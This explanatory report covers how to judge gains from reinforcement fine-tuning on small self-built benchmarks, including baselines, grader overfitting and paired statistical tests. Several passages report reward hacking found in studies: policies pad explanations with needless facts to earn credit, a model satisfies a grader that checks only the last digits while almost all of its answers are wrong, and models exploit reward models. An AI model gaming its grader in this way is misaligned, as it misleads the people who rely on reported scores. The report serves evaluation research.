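# Judging reported gains on small self-built benchmarks after training against a grader

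## How models are trained against a grader and scored on a small benchmark

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a language model to a task. The model writes answers, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a computer program, a model trained to predict human preferences, a language model with instructions, or a person. Companies and research groups use the method for work such as contract review, medical questions and programming. They often judge the result on a self-built benchmark, meaning a test set they wrote or assembled themselves. It may hold only a few dozen or a few hundred questions, and it is often scored by the same grader used in training.

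A model's score may rise after training against a grader because the model got better at the task. The starting score may also have been too low, the team may have been lucky on a short test or reported the best of many attempts, or the model may have picked up habits that earn marks without improving the answers. Knowing how the training uses a score helps to tell these causes apart.

### One round of training

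Researchers call the model under training the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training procedure. An older method needed a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO instead compares the policy's answers with one another.

Suppose a training question asks whether a tenant may end a lease early. The policy answers it eight times, and the answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and three pass, so the group's average is 0.375. The procedure then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

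$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. In the example, each pass has an advantage of +1.29 and each fail has an advantage of −0.77. The update changes the policy's weights so that the words of the passing answers become more probable and those of the failing answers less probable. To keep the change modest, training caps how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting far from an earlier version of the model. The updated policy then answers the next batch of questions.

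Training requires a large amount of grading. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers per question. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step and trained one of its models for 10,400 steps. That makes more than five million graded answers, far more than any team could pay people to read.

Under this formula, if every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is now winding down, warns that the method is useless for a model that always fails the task or already has the maximum score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain decisions, using a grader that checked only whether the answer named the right decision. The model almost always named it,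 so 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal.

The other consequence matters more for judging a reported gain. The formula uses only the grader's scores, so if one of the three passing answers about the lease is wrong and the grader missed the error, that answer still gets +1.29, the same as the two good ones. Such an undeserved pass is a false credit, and it makes whatever trick produced it more likely next time. The effect can be larger on a hard question, because a lone pass among eight answers has an advantage of +2.65.

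### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders compare text. A string check returns 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, while a similarity measure gives partial credit for a near match. OpenAI's *Graders* describes both, as well as graders that run a team's own Python code and combined graders that average several results. Graders like these work well for much of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-AI compared final answers with known solutions and ran the policy's code against prepared test cases. Such checks take little compute and are consistent, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. Moya, Thornley and Lin point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out.

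A reward model is a language model with an extra output that predicts a single score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. DeepSeek-AI trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs. It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that the models being trained learn to exploit them in large training runs. It used them for general questions, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training.

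String checks can't grade most contract review, so teams often use a language model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A grading prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the whole list and asks for one overall rating from 1 to 10. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the grader instead answers yes or no on each criterion, and a formula computes the score. It adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets to the weights of the undesirable ones that it avoids, then divides by the total weight. Say the lease question has three desirable criteria: cite the right clause (weight 5), state the notice period (3) and mention the penalty (2). It also has one undesirable criterion, inventing a clause (2). An answer whose only fault is omitting the penalty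 scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 12, or 0.83.

The score depends heavily on which model applies the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate graders with the majority verdict of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when the majority did not in 10.3% of all criterion judgments on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. The stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges and found that scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone.

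Each of these graders only approximates what the team cares about. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats human preference labels, AI judges and programmatic checks as compressed stand-ins for the real objective. In their account, a reward model reduces varied human judgments to one number, an AI judge has its own blind spots, and a program that checks final answers does not assess how the policy reached them.

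### Why specialist benchmarks are small

Writing questions is easier than getting answers that an expert will vouch for. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built the best-known contract dataset, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (*CUAD*, 2021), with dozens of legal experts, who produced over 13,000 annotations. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024), a later benchmark that reuses the material, estimates that this took more than 40 lawyers a year and would cost around $2 million to repeat. The cost estimate assumes 9,283 pages, at least four reviews of each page, five to ten minutes per review and $500 an hour. Those inputs give anything from about $1.5 million to $3.1 million, so the figure is rough, but the order of magnitude is clear.

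Most teams lack such a budget for a test set, and public datasets seldom match their task, so they write a small number of questions themselves. Training gives them little reason to write more. OpenAI's guide suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred training examples, and adds that even dozens can be useful if they are high quality.

Machine grading costs very little. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, paid about $12 for all the grading in a 50-step training run. Their settings imply roughly 12,800 graded answers. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each, at $500 an hour, would have charged more than half a million dollars. A team that has already built an automatic grader for training therefore has a strong financial reason to use it to score the test as well.

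### Sixty contract questions

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A team fine-tunes a model to answer questions about commercial contracts. For the test, it writes 60 questions, each with a short rubric, and keeps them out of the training data. A language model applies the rubrics, and an answer counts as correct if it meets every criterion. This language model was also the training grader, used in the same way to supply the scores during training. The model being tested gets 33 of the 60 questions right before training (55%) and 42 after (70%). The team reports a gain of 15 percentage points.

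Rao and Callison-Burch report a very similar result from a real run. They took 402 prompts that test how well a model follows detailed instructions, each with several criteria written by experts, and trained a model of 4 billion parameters on about four-fifths of them. Gemini 3 Flash was the grader throughout. On the remaining 81 prompts, the number of answers with a full score rose from 21 to 30, the same gain of nine as in the invented case. They acknowledge that they measured the model on those 81 prompts at ten checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) and reported the best result.

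### Overfitting to questions and overfitting to a grader

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. The standard precaution is to test on held-out questions, which the team has not used to train the model or make choices about it. This largely prevents memorization from inflating the result.

Training against a grader adds a separate failure, over-optimization. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert explains that overfitting makes the same measure give different results on different data, whereas over-optimization improves the policy on the measure after the measure has stopped tracking the goal. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the accompanying course, adds that the reward model's scores rise on the validation set too. "Grader overfitting" here means that the training grader's score rises without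 a matching rise in the quality it stands for.

Each of the two kinds of question can be scored by either of two kinds of grader, which gives four possible measurements. A grader is independent if it was not used in training or in choosing the final model.

| | Training grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Training questions** | The score that training pushes up directly | Whether answers to familiar questions got better |
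| **Held-out questions** | The usual headline figure, such as 33 to 42 out of 60 | Whether answers to new questions got better |

Ordinary overfitting appears as a gap between the rows. If the contract model passed 95% of its training questions and 58% of comparable new ones, with the same grader marking both, the team would suspect memorization. Grader overfitting appears as a gap between the columns, when two graders mark the same answers and only the training grader's score has gone up. A team that writes another 60 questions but marks them with the old grader is still using only the left-hand column, so it is testing for memorization again and not for grader overfitting.

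Arunkumar and colleagues measured the gap between a training grader's score and an exact score. Their policy explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could work out exactly which facts had decided the matter. One of their training graders rewarded explanations whose cited facts were sufficient to settle the decision. It did not penalize extra facts, so the policy learned to add them, and late in training a typical explanation cited eight facts when three were enough. The padding carried over to 96 held-out cases under rules that the policy had never trained on. On those cases, the training grader's score was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 before training to 0.667. The size of the harm to expect is less certain. In ten replication runs, the policy always ended below one trained on the exact score, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096,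 compared with about 0.22 in the original run.

Moya and colleagues found a much wider gap using a task designed to produce one. A small model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The result can't be used to estimate how often real projects go this wrong, because the prompts offered the shortcut and the model had seen examples of it before reinforcement learning began. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on unseen prompts while getting nearly every answer wrong.

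Their paper also contains a proof that the training grader's errors cannot be detected from its own scores. The proof compares two worlds with the same prompts, grader and training run. In one, every answer the grader accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The grader returns the same scores in both, so the training records are identical. Any check computed from those records must therefore report errors equally often in both worlds, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to new questions as long as the old grader is the only source of scores. A person who reads the answers can tell the two worlds apart, but only by using outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, and is then acting as an independent grader.

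Two graders can differ in strictness before any training, so the gap between their columns matters only if it grows. Suppose a stricter independent grader passes 28 of the contract model's answers before training and 37 after. It is five below the training grader both times, so the gain of nine stands. If it instead passes only 29 after training, most of the gain exists only under the training grader.

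Both graders also need to mark the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the prompts, answers, rubrics and scoring formula fixed and changed only the grader, so any difference in scores comes from the grading. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a second judge, but they had the models write new answers for it. The average gain fell from 0.039 to 0.023, and chance could easily produce a gain of 0.023. As Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge, the answers and the judge changed together, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

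### Four rival explanations of a gain

The gain of nine questions may be partly due to a weak baseline, the score against which the team measures improvement. The untrained model may have lost marks because of the format of its answers or a careless prompt, rather than errors in contract law. A better prompt might have raised its score from 33 to 39 without training, in which case training accounts for only three of the nine extra questions.

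A score on 60 questions depends partly on chance. The same model will pass a slightly different number each time it answers them, and a different set of 60 would shift the total again. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty, and it is wide for a test this short.

Training produces many checkpoints, and teams also try several prompts and settings. If they keep the version that scored highest on the 60 questions, they tend to keep a lucky one, and the reported score is partly due to luck. Some of this selection can happen automatically. For example, OpenAI's service saves the three checkpoints with the highest average validation score from the training grader.

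The last of the four is grader overfitting. The 42 passes may include false credits that the policy has learned to get, for instance by mentioning every clause that might be relevant to meet a criterion that requires the right one.

These explanations can all be true of one result, each accounting for a few of the nine questions. The order in which to check them depends mostly on how much work each check takes. Building a better baseline takes an afternoon of prompting, the question-by-question results are enough to work out the role of chance, and a team that kept records can say how many versions it tried. Only the check for grader overfitting needs a second grader, and in a field like contract law, getting a trustworthy one may mean paying a lawyer.

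## Checking the baseline and the headline number

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it depends as much on the starting score as on the final one. Before looking for causes, a reader should check what the starting score was, how carefully the team measured it, and what unit the team used to report the gain.

### Points and percent

A model that goes from 50% of questions right to 60% has gained 10 percentage points, or 20 percent of its starting score. The contract model's rise from 55% to 70% is a gain of 15 points, or 27 percent. Its wrong answers fall from 27 to 18, so the team could also advertise a third fewer errors. All three figures are correct, but someone who sees only one can't work out the others without the starting score.

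Relative gains become almost meaningless when the starting score is near zero. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, list a small Llama model whose reported score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 0.6% to 50.0% after fine-tuning. That is a gain of 49.4 points, or more than 8,000 percent. A gain written as "21.4%" can be ambiguous, because researchers often use the percent sign when they mean points. Reporting the counts, such as 33 and 42 out of 60, avoids this ambiguity.

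### OpenAI's customer results

In May 2025, OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model to outside developers and publicized results from companies that had already tried it. VentureBeat reported figures for six of them but gave no test-set sizes. Two of the figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's selections that are correct with the share of all correct items that it finds.

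| Customer and task | Reported result | Starting score | Grader published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance, tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy | Not given | Yes |
| Ambience Healthcare, medical codes | 12 points above physicians | Not given | No |
| Harvey, legal citations | F1 up 20% | Not given | Yes |
| Runloop, code for Stripe's payment service | 12% improvement | Not given | Yes |
| Milo, scheduling | 25 points on complex cases | Not given | No |
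| SafetyKit, content moderation | F1 from 86% to 90% | 86% | No |

The last column is based on OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, which lists a grader for three of the six tasks. VentureBeat's report does not say whether the training graders also scored the tests.

Only SafetyKit's result can be converted from one unit to another. Its gain of 4 points is a relative gain of 4.7% and closes 29% of the distance to a perfect score. Accordance's 39% could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the untrained model got 40% of the tax questions right, the trained one got 56% under the first reading and 79% under the second. Ambience's figure compares the trained model with physicians, so it doesn't measure the gain from training, and the untrained model may already have beaten them.

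Few people can now reproduce these results. OpenAI has closed the service to new users, and existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

### How a weak test of the base model creates a gain

Suppose the contract team tells its model to end each answer with a line naming the governing clause, but includes no worked example in the prompt. A short program then looks for that line. The untrained model often names the clause in the middle of a paragraph, so the program finds nothing and the answer fails. Other answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion.

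Training removes such faults quickly. Only answers in the expected form can pass, so every update that reinforces passing answers also reinforces the form. The trained model then scores higher on the 60 questions even if the content of its answers about contracts has not improved.

Prompt layout alone can change a model's score substantially. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Alibaba's Qwen family with and without the official chat template, a set of markers that lay a prompt out as a conversation. The template lowered the MATH-500 scores of two base models, which had never trained on conversations in that layout, by 20 to 28 points. The scores of three models that had trained on conversations changed by less than five points. A team that tests a base model with the template and then trains it with the template will record most of the recovery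 of those lost points as a gain.

The trained and base models can also get different numbers of attempts. Researchers often report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right. A model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, since 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which the trained model gets many attempts and the base model gets one or a few. Part of the reported improvement then comes from the extra attempts.

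They also show how a model can raise its score by declining fewer questions, if the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a model of the same size trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 103. Of the questions both attempted, the first answered 12.5% correctly and the second 10.0%. In contract review, a confident guess may be worse than an admission of doubt.

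### The 2025 audit

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with scores that Qwen's developers or a separate standardized evaluation had published for the same models. Most of the papers had started from a score that was much too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly tested. The three researchers suspected wrong formats, poor extraction of answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), short length limits and missing examples, all of which a team can fix without training the model.

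In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, with five different rewards. The first rewarded correct answers, and the second rewarded the answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries. The third rewarded answers that matched a label known to be wrong. The fourth rewarded any answer that contained a box for the final result, whatever was in it, and the fifth was a coin flip. All five raised the score on MATH-500, a strange result that had drawn attention to the paper. The paper reported a score of 49.4% before training, while the audit used 64.3% for the same untrained model, taken from the standardized evaluation.

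| Reward | Reported gain (points) | Final score | Gain counted from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5% | +14.2 |
| Most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5% | +12.2 |
| Wrong answer | +24.1 | 73.5% | +9.2 |
| Coin flip | +21.4 | 70.8% | +6.5 |
| Box in the answer | +13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

Measured from the higher baseline, the coin flip's gain shrinks by more than two-thirds and the gain from rewarding a box disappears. But the last column mixes two test setups, because the auditors compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models. A better setup might have raised the trained scores too. Their comparison shows that the reported gains are uncertain by as much as 15 points, but not that the true gains are small. They asked that future papers release their trained models and individual answers so that others can test the baseline and trained models with the same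 setup.

The Spurious Rewards team's own follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, makes the low baseline easier to believe. It reports that putting meaningless Latin filler text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with the coin flip did.

Published scores for trained models can also be hard to reproduce. Tu and colleagues reran seven models under one setup, averaging 32 attempts per question. Of the 14 scores they checked, eight had been higher in the original reports and six had been lower, so the original reports did not always overstate performance. The largest gap was for Open-RS3-1.5B on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition test, where the reported score was 46.7% and the new one was 30.9%. That is a difference of fewer than five questions, and Tu and colleagues caution that some gaps come from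 different ways of averaging attempts.

### Why a coin flip can raise a score

Random rewards seem to have had some effect even when measured against the audit's baseline. This is unexpected because good and bad answers pass equally often, so the updates should cancel out. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, GRPO's cap on each update.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the policy picks a certain word with probability 0.85 and the cap is 20% either way, so the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Under random rewards, the average update pushes the probability up if it has dropped below the lower limit and down if it has passed the upper one. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the upward push happens, and the likely word becomes even more likely. For a word with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The policy can reach both, so there is little bias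 in either direction. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias toward likely choices in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward the option the model already preferred, but an older, simpler algorithm did not.

A random reward can therefore strengthen habits the model already has, which helps if those habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, which it cannot run. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, 65% of its answers contained code before training and over 90% did afterward. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Writing code more often can't explain the whole gain, though. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, a model that wrote code every time would have scored 60.9%, which is 11.5 points above the baseline, but the random reward added 21.4 points.

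Llama and OLMo models, which lack this habit, mostly stayed flat or got worse under the same training recipe and rewards. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a new reward is good.

### Memorized test questions

Wu and colleagues explain the result differently. They suspected that Qwen had seen the test during its original training, and checked by showing models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released later, Qwen's rate of exact completion was zero. Tu and colleagues repeated the check with 80% of each problem and found a similar contrast between MATH-500 and newer problems.

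This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of the test, but it is less clear that memorization explains the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, trained on 700 and kept 300 for validation. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made the model collapse. However, long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and the correct reward in this experiment gave partial credit for close answers. Either difference may partly explain the contrast with MATH-500. The original *Spurious Rewards* results still support the memorization explanation. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models, rewards other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

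Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reply that random rewards can help even without contamination. They note that their training data does not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not address Wu and colleagues' evidence, which concerns the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, offers stronger support for the reply by noting that one study found gains on models outside the Qwen family. The review treats the cause as open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

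An advantage of a self-built benchmark is that a model can't have memorized unpublished questions, though it may have memorized passages they quote from public contracts, such as those in CUAD. A team can check for memorization by giving the model the first part of each question and counting how often it supplies the rest word for word.

### Adapting every model before the comparison

If unfamiliarity with a test lowers the baseline, one remedy is to familiarize both models with it first. Wang and Heckel first train each model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which teaches the expected form. They then train it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whatever answer the model gives most often.

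In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. That gap almost vanished after the base and fine-tuned models had all gone through the two steps. The Llama model that had scored 0.6% rose to 40.5%, while its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which shrank the gap from 49.4 points to 5.8. The procedure does not erase every difference, since models trained on the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead.

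One worry is that the base model has now trained on the test, but Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 in half, adapted models on one half and found nearly the same scores on the other. The procedure is still reinforcement learning, though, and may teach more than the form of an answer. The safest reading is that most of the elaborate recipes added little beyond what this minimal one can. This doesn't show that the base model could have done as well with a better prompt.

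The same effect appears in specialist work, which is closer to the contract example. On a benchmark of clinical diagnoses, adaptation raised the score of the small model Gemma-3-1B from 21.9%, which is worse than random guessing, to 42.3%, and that of the medical model MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. The method also carries a risk on such tasks. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step for another small model, that model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because it could agree with itself by repeating the same answer.

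### Setups fitted to one model

The same problem arises when a team compares its model with somebody else's. Suppose the contract team also tests a rival company's model. The team's model gets 42 of the 60 questions right with the prompt and answer format that the team developed for it, and 36 with a plain prompt that favors neither model. The rival's model gets 39 with the plain prompt. Comparing 42 with 39 puts the team's model three questions ahead, but it is three behind when both models get the plain prompt.

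Adapting a setup is fine as long as both models get the help, and a customer who would use the model that way may care most about the adapted score. Teams that fine-tune a model can easily end up helping only that model, because they spend weeks adjusting prompts and answer formats around it and measure the base model once, on the first day.

### Rerunning the baseline and adding a control run

The contract team can start by reading the 27 answers the untrained model got wrong. If several stop mid-sentence or name the right clause in the wrong place, the baseline is too low. The team should then write the best prompt it can, with worked examples, and use the sampling settings the model's developer recommends. It should test prompts on other questions, to avoid picking one that just happened to do well on these 60.

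Both models then answer the 60 questions again with that prompt, the same length limit and the same number of attempts. The trained model needs retesting too because the better prompt may also help it. If the untrained model now gets 39 right and the trained one 43, the gain from training is four questions.

A control run shows how much of the remaining gain depends on the grader's judgments. The team trains a second copy of the base model on the same questions with the same settings, but replaces the grader with a reward that uses no knowledge of contract law. The reward can be a coin flip for each answer, or a pass for every answer that has the required form. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes the coin flip for much the same purpose, to measure how well a model can learn a task without being told which answers are right.

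The format-only reward is usually the better choice for a small project. A coin-flip reward mainly amplifies what a model already does, and on many models it does nothing useful, so a flat result is weak evidence about the effect of formatting. It can also take time to work. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after 100 steps, so a team that stopped early would have missed the effect. Either control should run for as long as the real training, and preferably more than once, because results vary between runs.

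OpenAI charged $100 per hour at launch, according to VentureBeat, so a four-hour control run would have added only $400. Neither of these rewards needs a paid grader.

If the format-only copy gets 41 questions right, two of the four extra passes would have come from practice with the format, and at most two depend on what the grader rewarded in the content. The control can't show whether those two answers are better, because a reward that ignores content can't teach the policy to exploit the grader's blind spots. Any undeserved passes the policy learned to get from the real grader are therefore still part of the difference between the two runs.

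## How large a gain chance can produce on a small benchmark

A team can measure its baseline properly and still report a gain that is mostly due to chance. Suppose the contract team reruns the untrained model with a good prompt and the scores stay at 33 and 42 out of 60. The next step is to calculate how large a gain chance alone could produce on a test this short.

### The error on one score

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score on a sample of questions and the score on an unlimited supply of similar ones. For a share $\hat p$ of correct answers on $n$ independent questions, it is

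$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The trained model's score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) = 0.059, or 5.9 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 58% to 82%. The 95% means that if many teams each wrote their own 60 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score.

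The calculation assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation for thousands of questions and a poor one for a few. A model that answers 20 out of 20 correctly has a standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if nobody could doubt that it was perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true score that would make the observed score unsurprising:

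$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval for a score of 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%. For the contract model, the interval is 42% to 67% before training and 57% to 80% after.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the usual interval misses the true score. They drew 100 true scores at random, simulated 200 tests for each at lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted the intervals that contained the true score. The 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. Intervals from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results thousands of times, also fell short. The Wilson interval came close to 95% at every length, as did a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all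 true scores as equally likely and updates on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one, and the two intervals are almost identical for a score of 42 out of 60.

The size of the problem depends on the score. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated models with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The usual interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 questions, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100, while the Wilson interval stayed near 95%. On samples from real benchmark results, which include fewer extreme scores, the usual interval contained the true rate 85% of the time with 15 questions and 95% with 100. Switching to Wilson moves the limits by only a point or so for a score of 70% on 60 questions, but it would matter much more for a model that got 58 of the 60 right.

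These formulas don't work for the F1 scores that some of OpenAI's customers reported, because F1 is not an average over questions. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian simulation based on the counts of correct selections, wrong selections and missed items.

### Comparing the same questions before and after

The contract model's two intervals overlap, but we can't tell from that whether the model improved. We can start by comparing the two scores directly, as if they came from separate tests. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.059² + 0.064²), or 8.7 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −2 to 32 points.

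This wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A very hard question lowers both scores and says nothing about the difference between them. A paired comparison looks at each question separately:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 27 | 6 |
| **Wrong before training** | 15 | 12 |

McNemar's test ignores the 39 questions that had the same result both times. Of the 21 questions that changed, 15 improved and 6 got worse. If training made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. The test calculates the probability that 21 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 6, in either direction. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result with a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant.

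One version of the test uses the bell curve. The gap between improvements and losses is 9. For 21 coin flips, that gap has a standard deviation of √21, or 4.58, so the observed gap is 1.96 standard deviations from zero and p is 0.0495. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which tested models on 100 questions before and after fine-tuning, uses a matching formula for the standard error of the gain. With $b$ losses and $c$ improvements, it is

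$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

For the contract model, the paired standard error is 7.4 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 29.5 points. Pairing cut the standard error to 85% of its unpaired value. In the language-transfer experiments, paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model.

The exact version of McNemar's test counts the coin-flip outcomes directly. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used it to compare a Yiddish language model with the Llama model of similar size. On the contract results, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.078, so the difference across the same 60 pairs of answers is significant only under the other version of the test.

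### Why the two tests disagree

The number of improvements has to be a whole number, while the bell curve is smooth. With 21 flips, a split of 15 to 6 or more uneven has a probability of 0.078, a split of 16 to 5 or more uneven has a probability of 0.027, and no split has a probability between those two. The exact version counts the full probability of exactly 15, while the bell-curve version measures only the area beyond 15 and so leaves out about half of it.

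The exact test is conservative as a result. A team with 21 changed questions that requires p below 0.05 needs a split of at least 16 to 5, so its false-alarm rate is 2.7% rather than 5%. The mid-p test is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 15 to 6, it gives p = 0.052. In Arawjo's simulations of 20 to 100 questions, the exact test raised false alarms 1.0% of the time and detected 28% of the real differences. The mid-p test raised false alarms 1.9% of the time and detected 33%, and Arawjo recommends it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 questions change and a corrected bell-curve version otherwise.

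Arawjo recommends estimating the size of the gain with the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one each to the counts of improvements and losses. The interval runs from −0.2 to 29.2 points. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for paired results, but Arawjo found that Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms, and that the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 questions.

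By any of these methods, chance alone would produce a split this uneven between one time in 20 and one time in 13, so the choice of test should not decide whether the contract model improved. The true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 points. The p-value is not the probability that the gain is luck, and estimating that probability requires a starting assumption. If every possible share of improvements among the changed questions was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the trained model is better is about 97%. All these figures assume that the grader was right about each pass and that the team did not pick this checkpoint because it had the best score.

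Total scores don't show how many questions improved and how many got worse. A rise from 33 to 42 could come from nine improvements and no losses, which gives an exact p-value of 0.004, or from 27 improvements and 18 losses, which gives about 0.23. Publishing the results for each question lets readers tell these cases apart.

When a report gives only totals, a reader can roughly estimate the paired standard error of a difference from the standard error of one model's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two were usually close across many model pairs and benchmarks. For the contract test, this rule of thumb gives about 6 points, slightly less than the 7.4 from the full table.

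### Several questions about one contract

All these formulas assume independent questions. If the team wrote five questions about each of 12 contracts, a model that misreads one contract may get all five of its questions wrong. If results within a contract have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the 60 questions provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error of the trained model's score rises from 5.9 to 8.8 points.

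Researchers with large benchmarks usually correct the standard error for such clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that this correction is unreliable on small tests, but that a Bayesian model worked at every test length. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, scattered around the tested model's overall rate by an amount estimated from the data. Bowyer and colleagues provide a few lines of code for it. A team that hasn't written its test yet can more simply use more contracts and ask fewer questions about each.

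### Questions, runs and training seeds

Chance affects the contract result through which 60 questions the team wrote, which answers the models gave, and which path training followed.

Wang separates the first two with a standard result about variance. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model passes question $i$ on a single try. The variance of one pass-or-fail result is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{result}) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)$$

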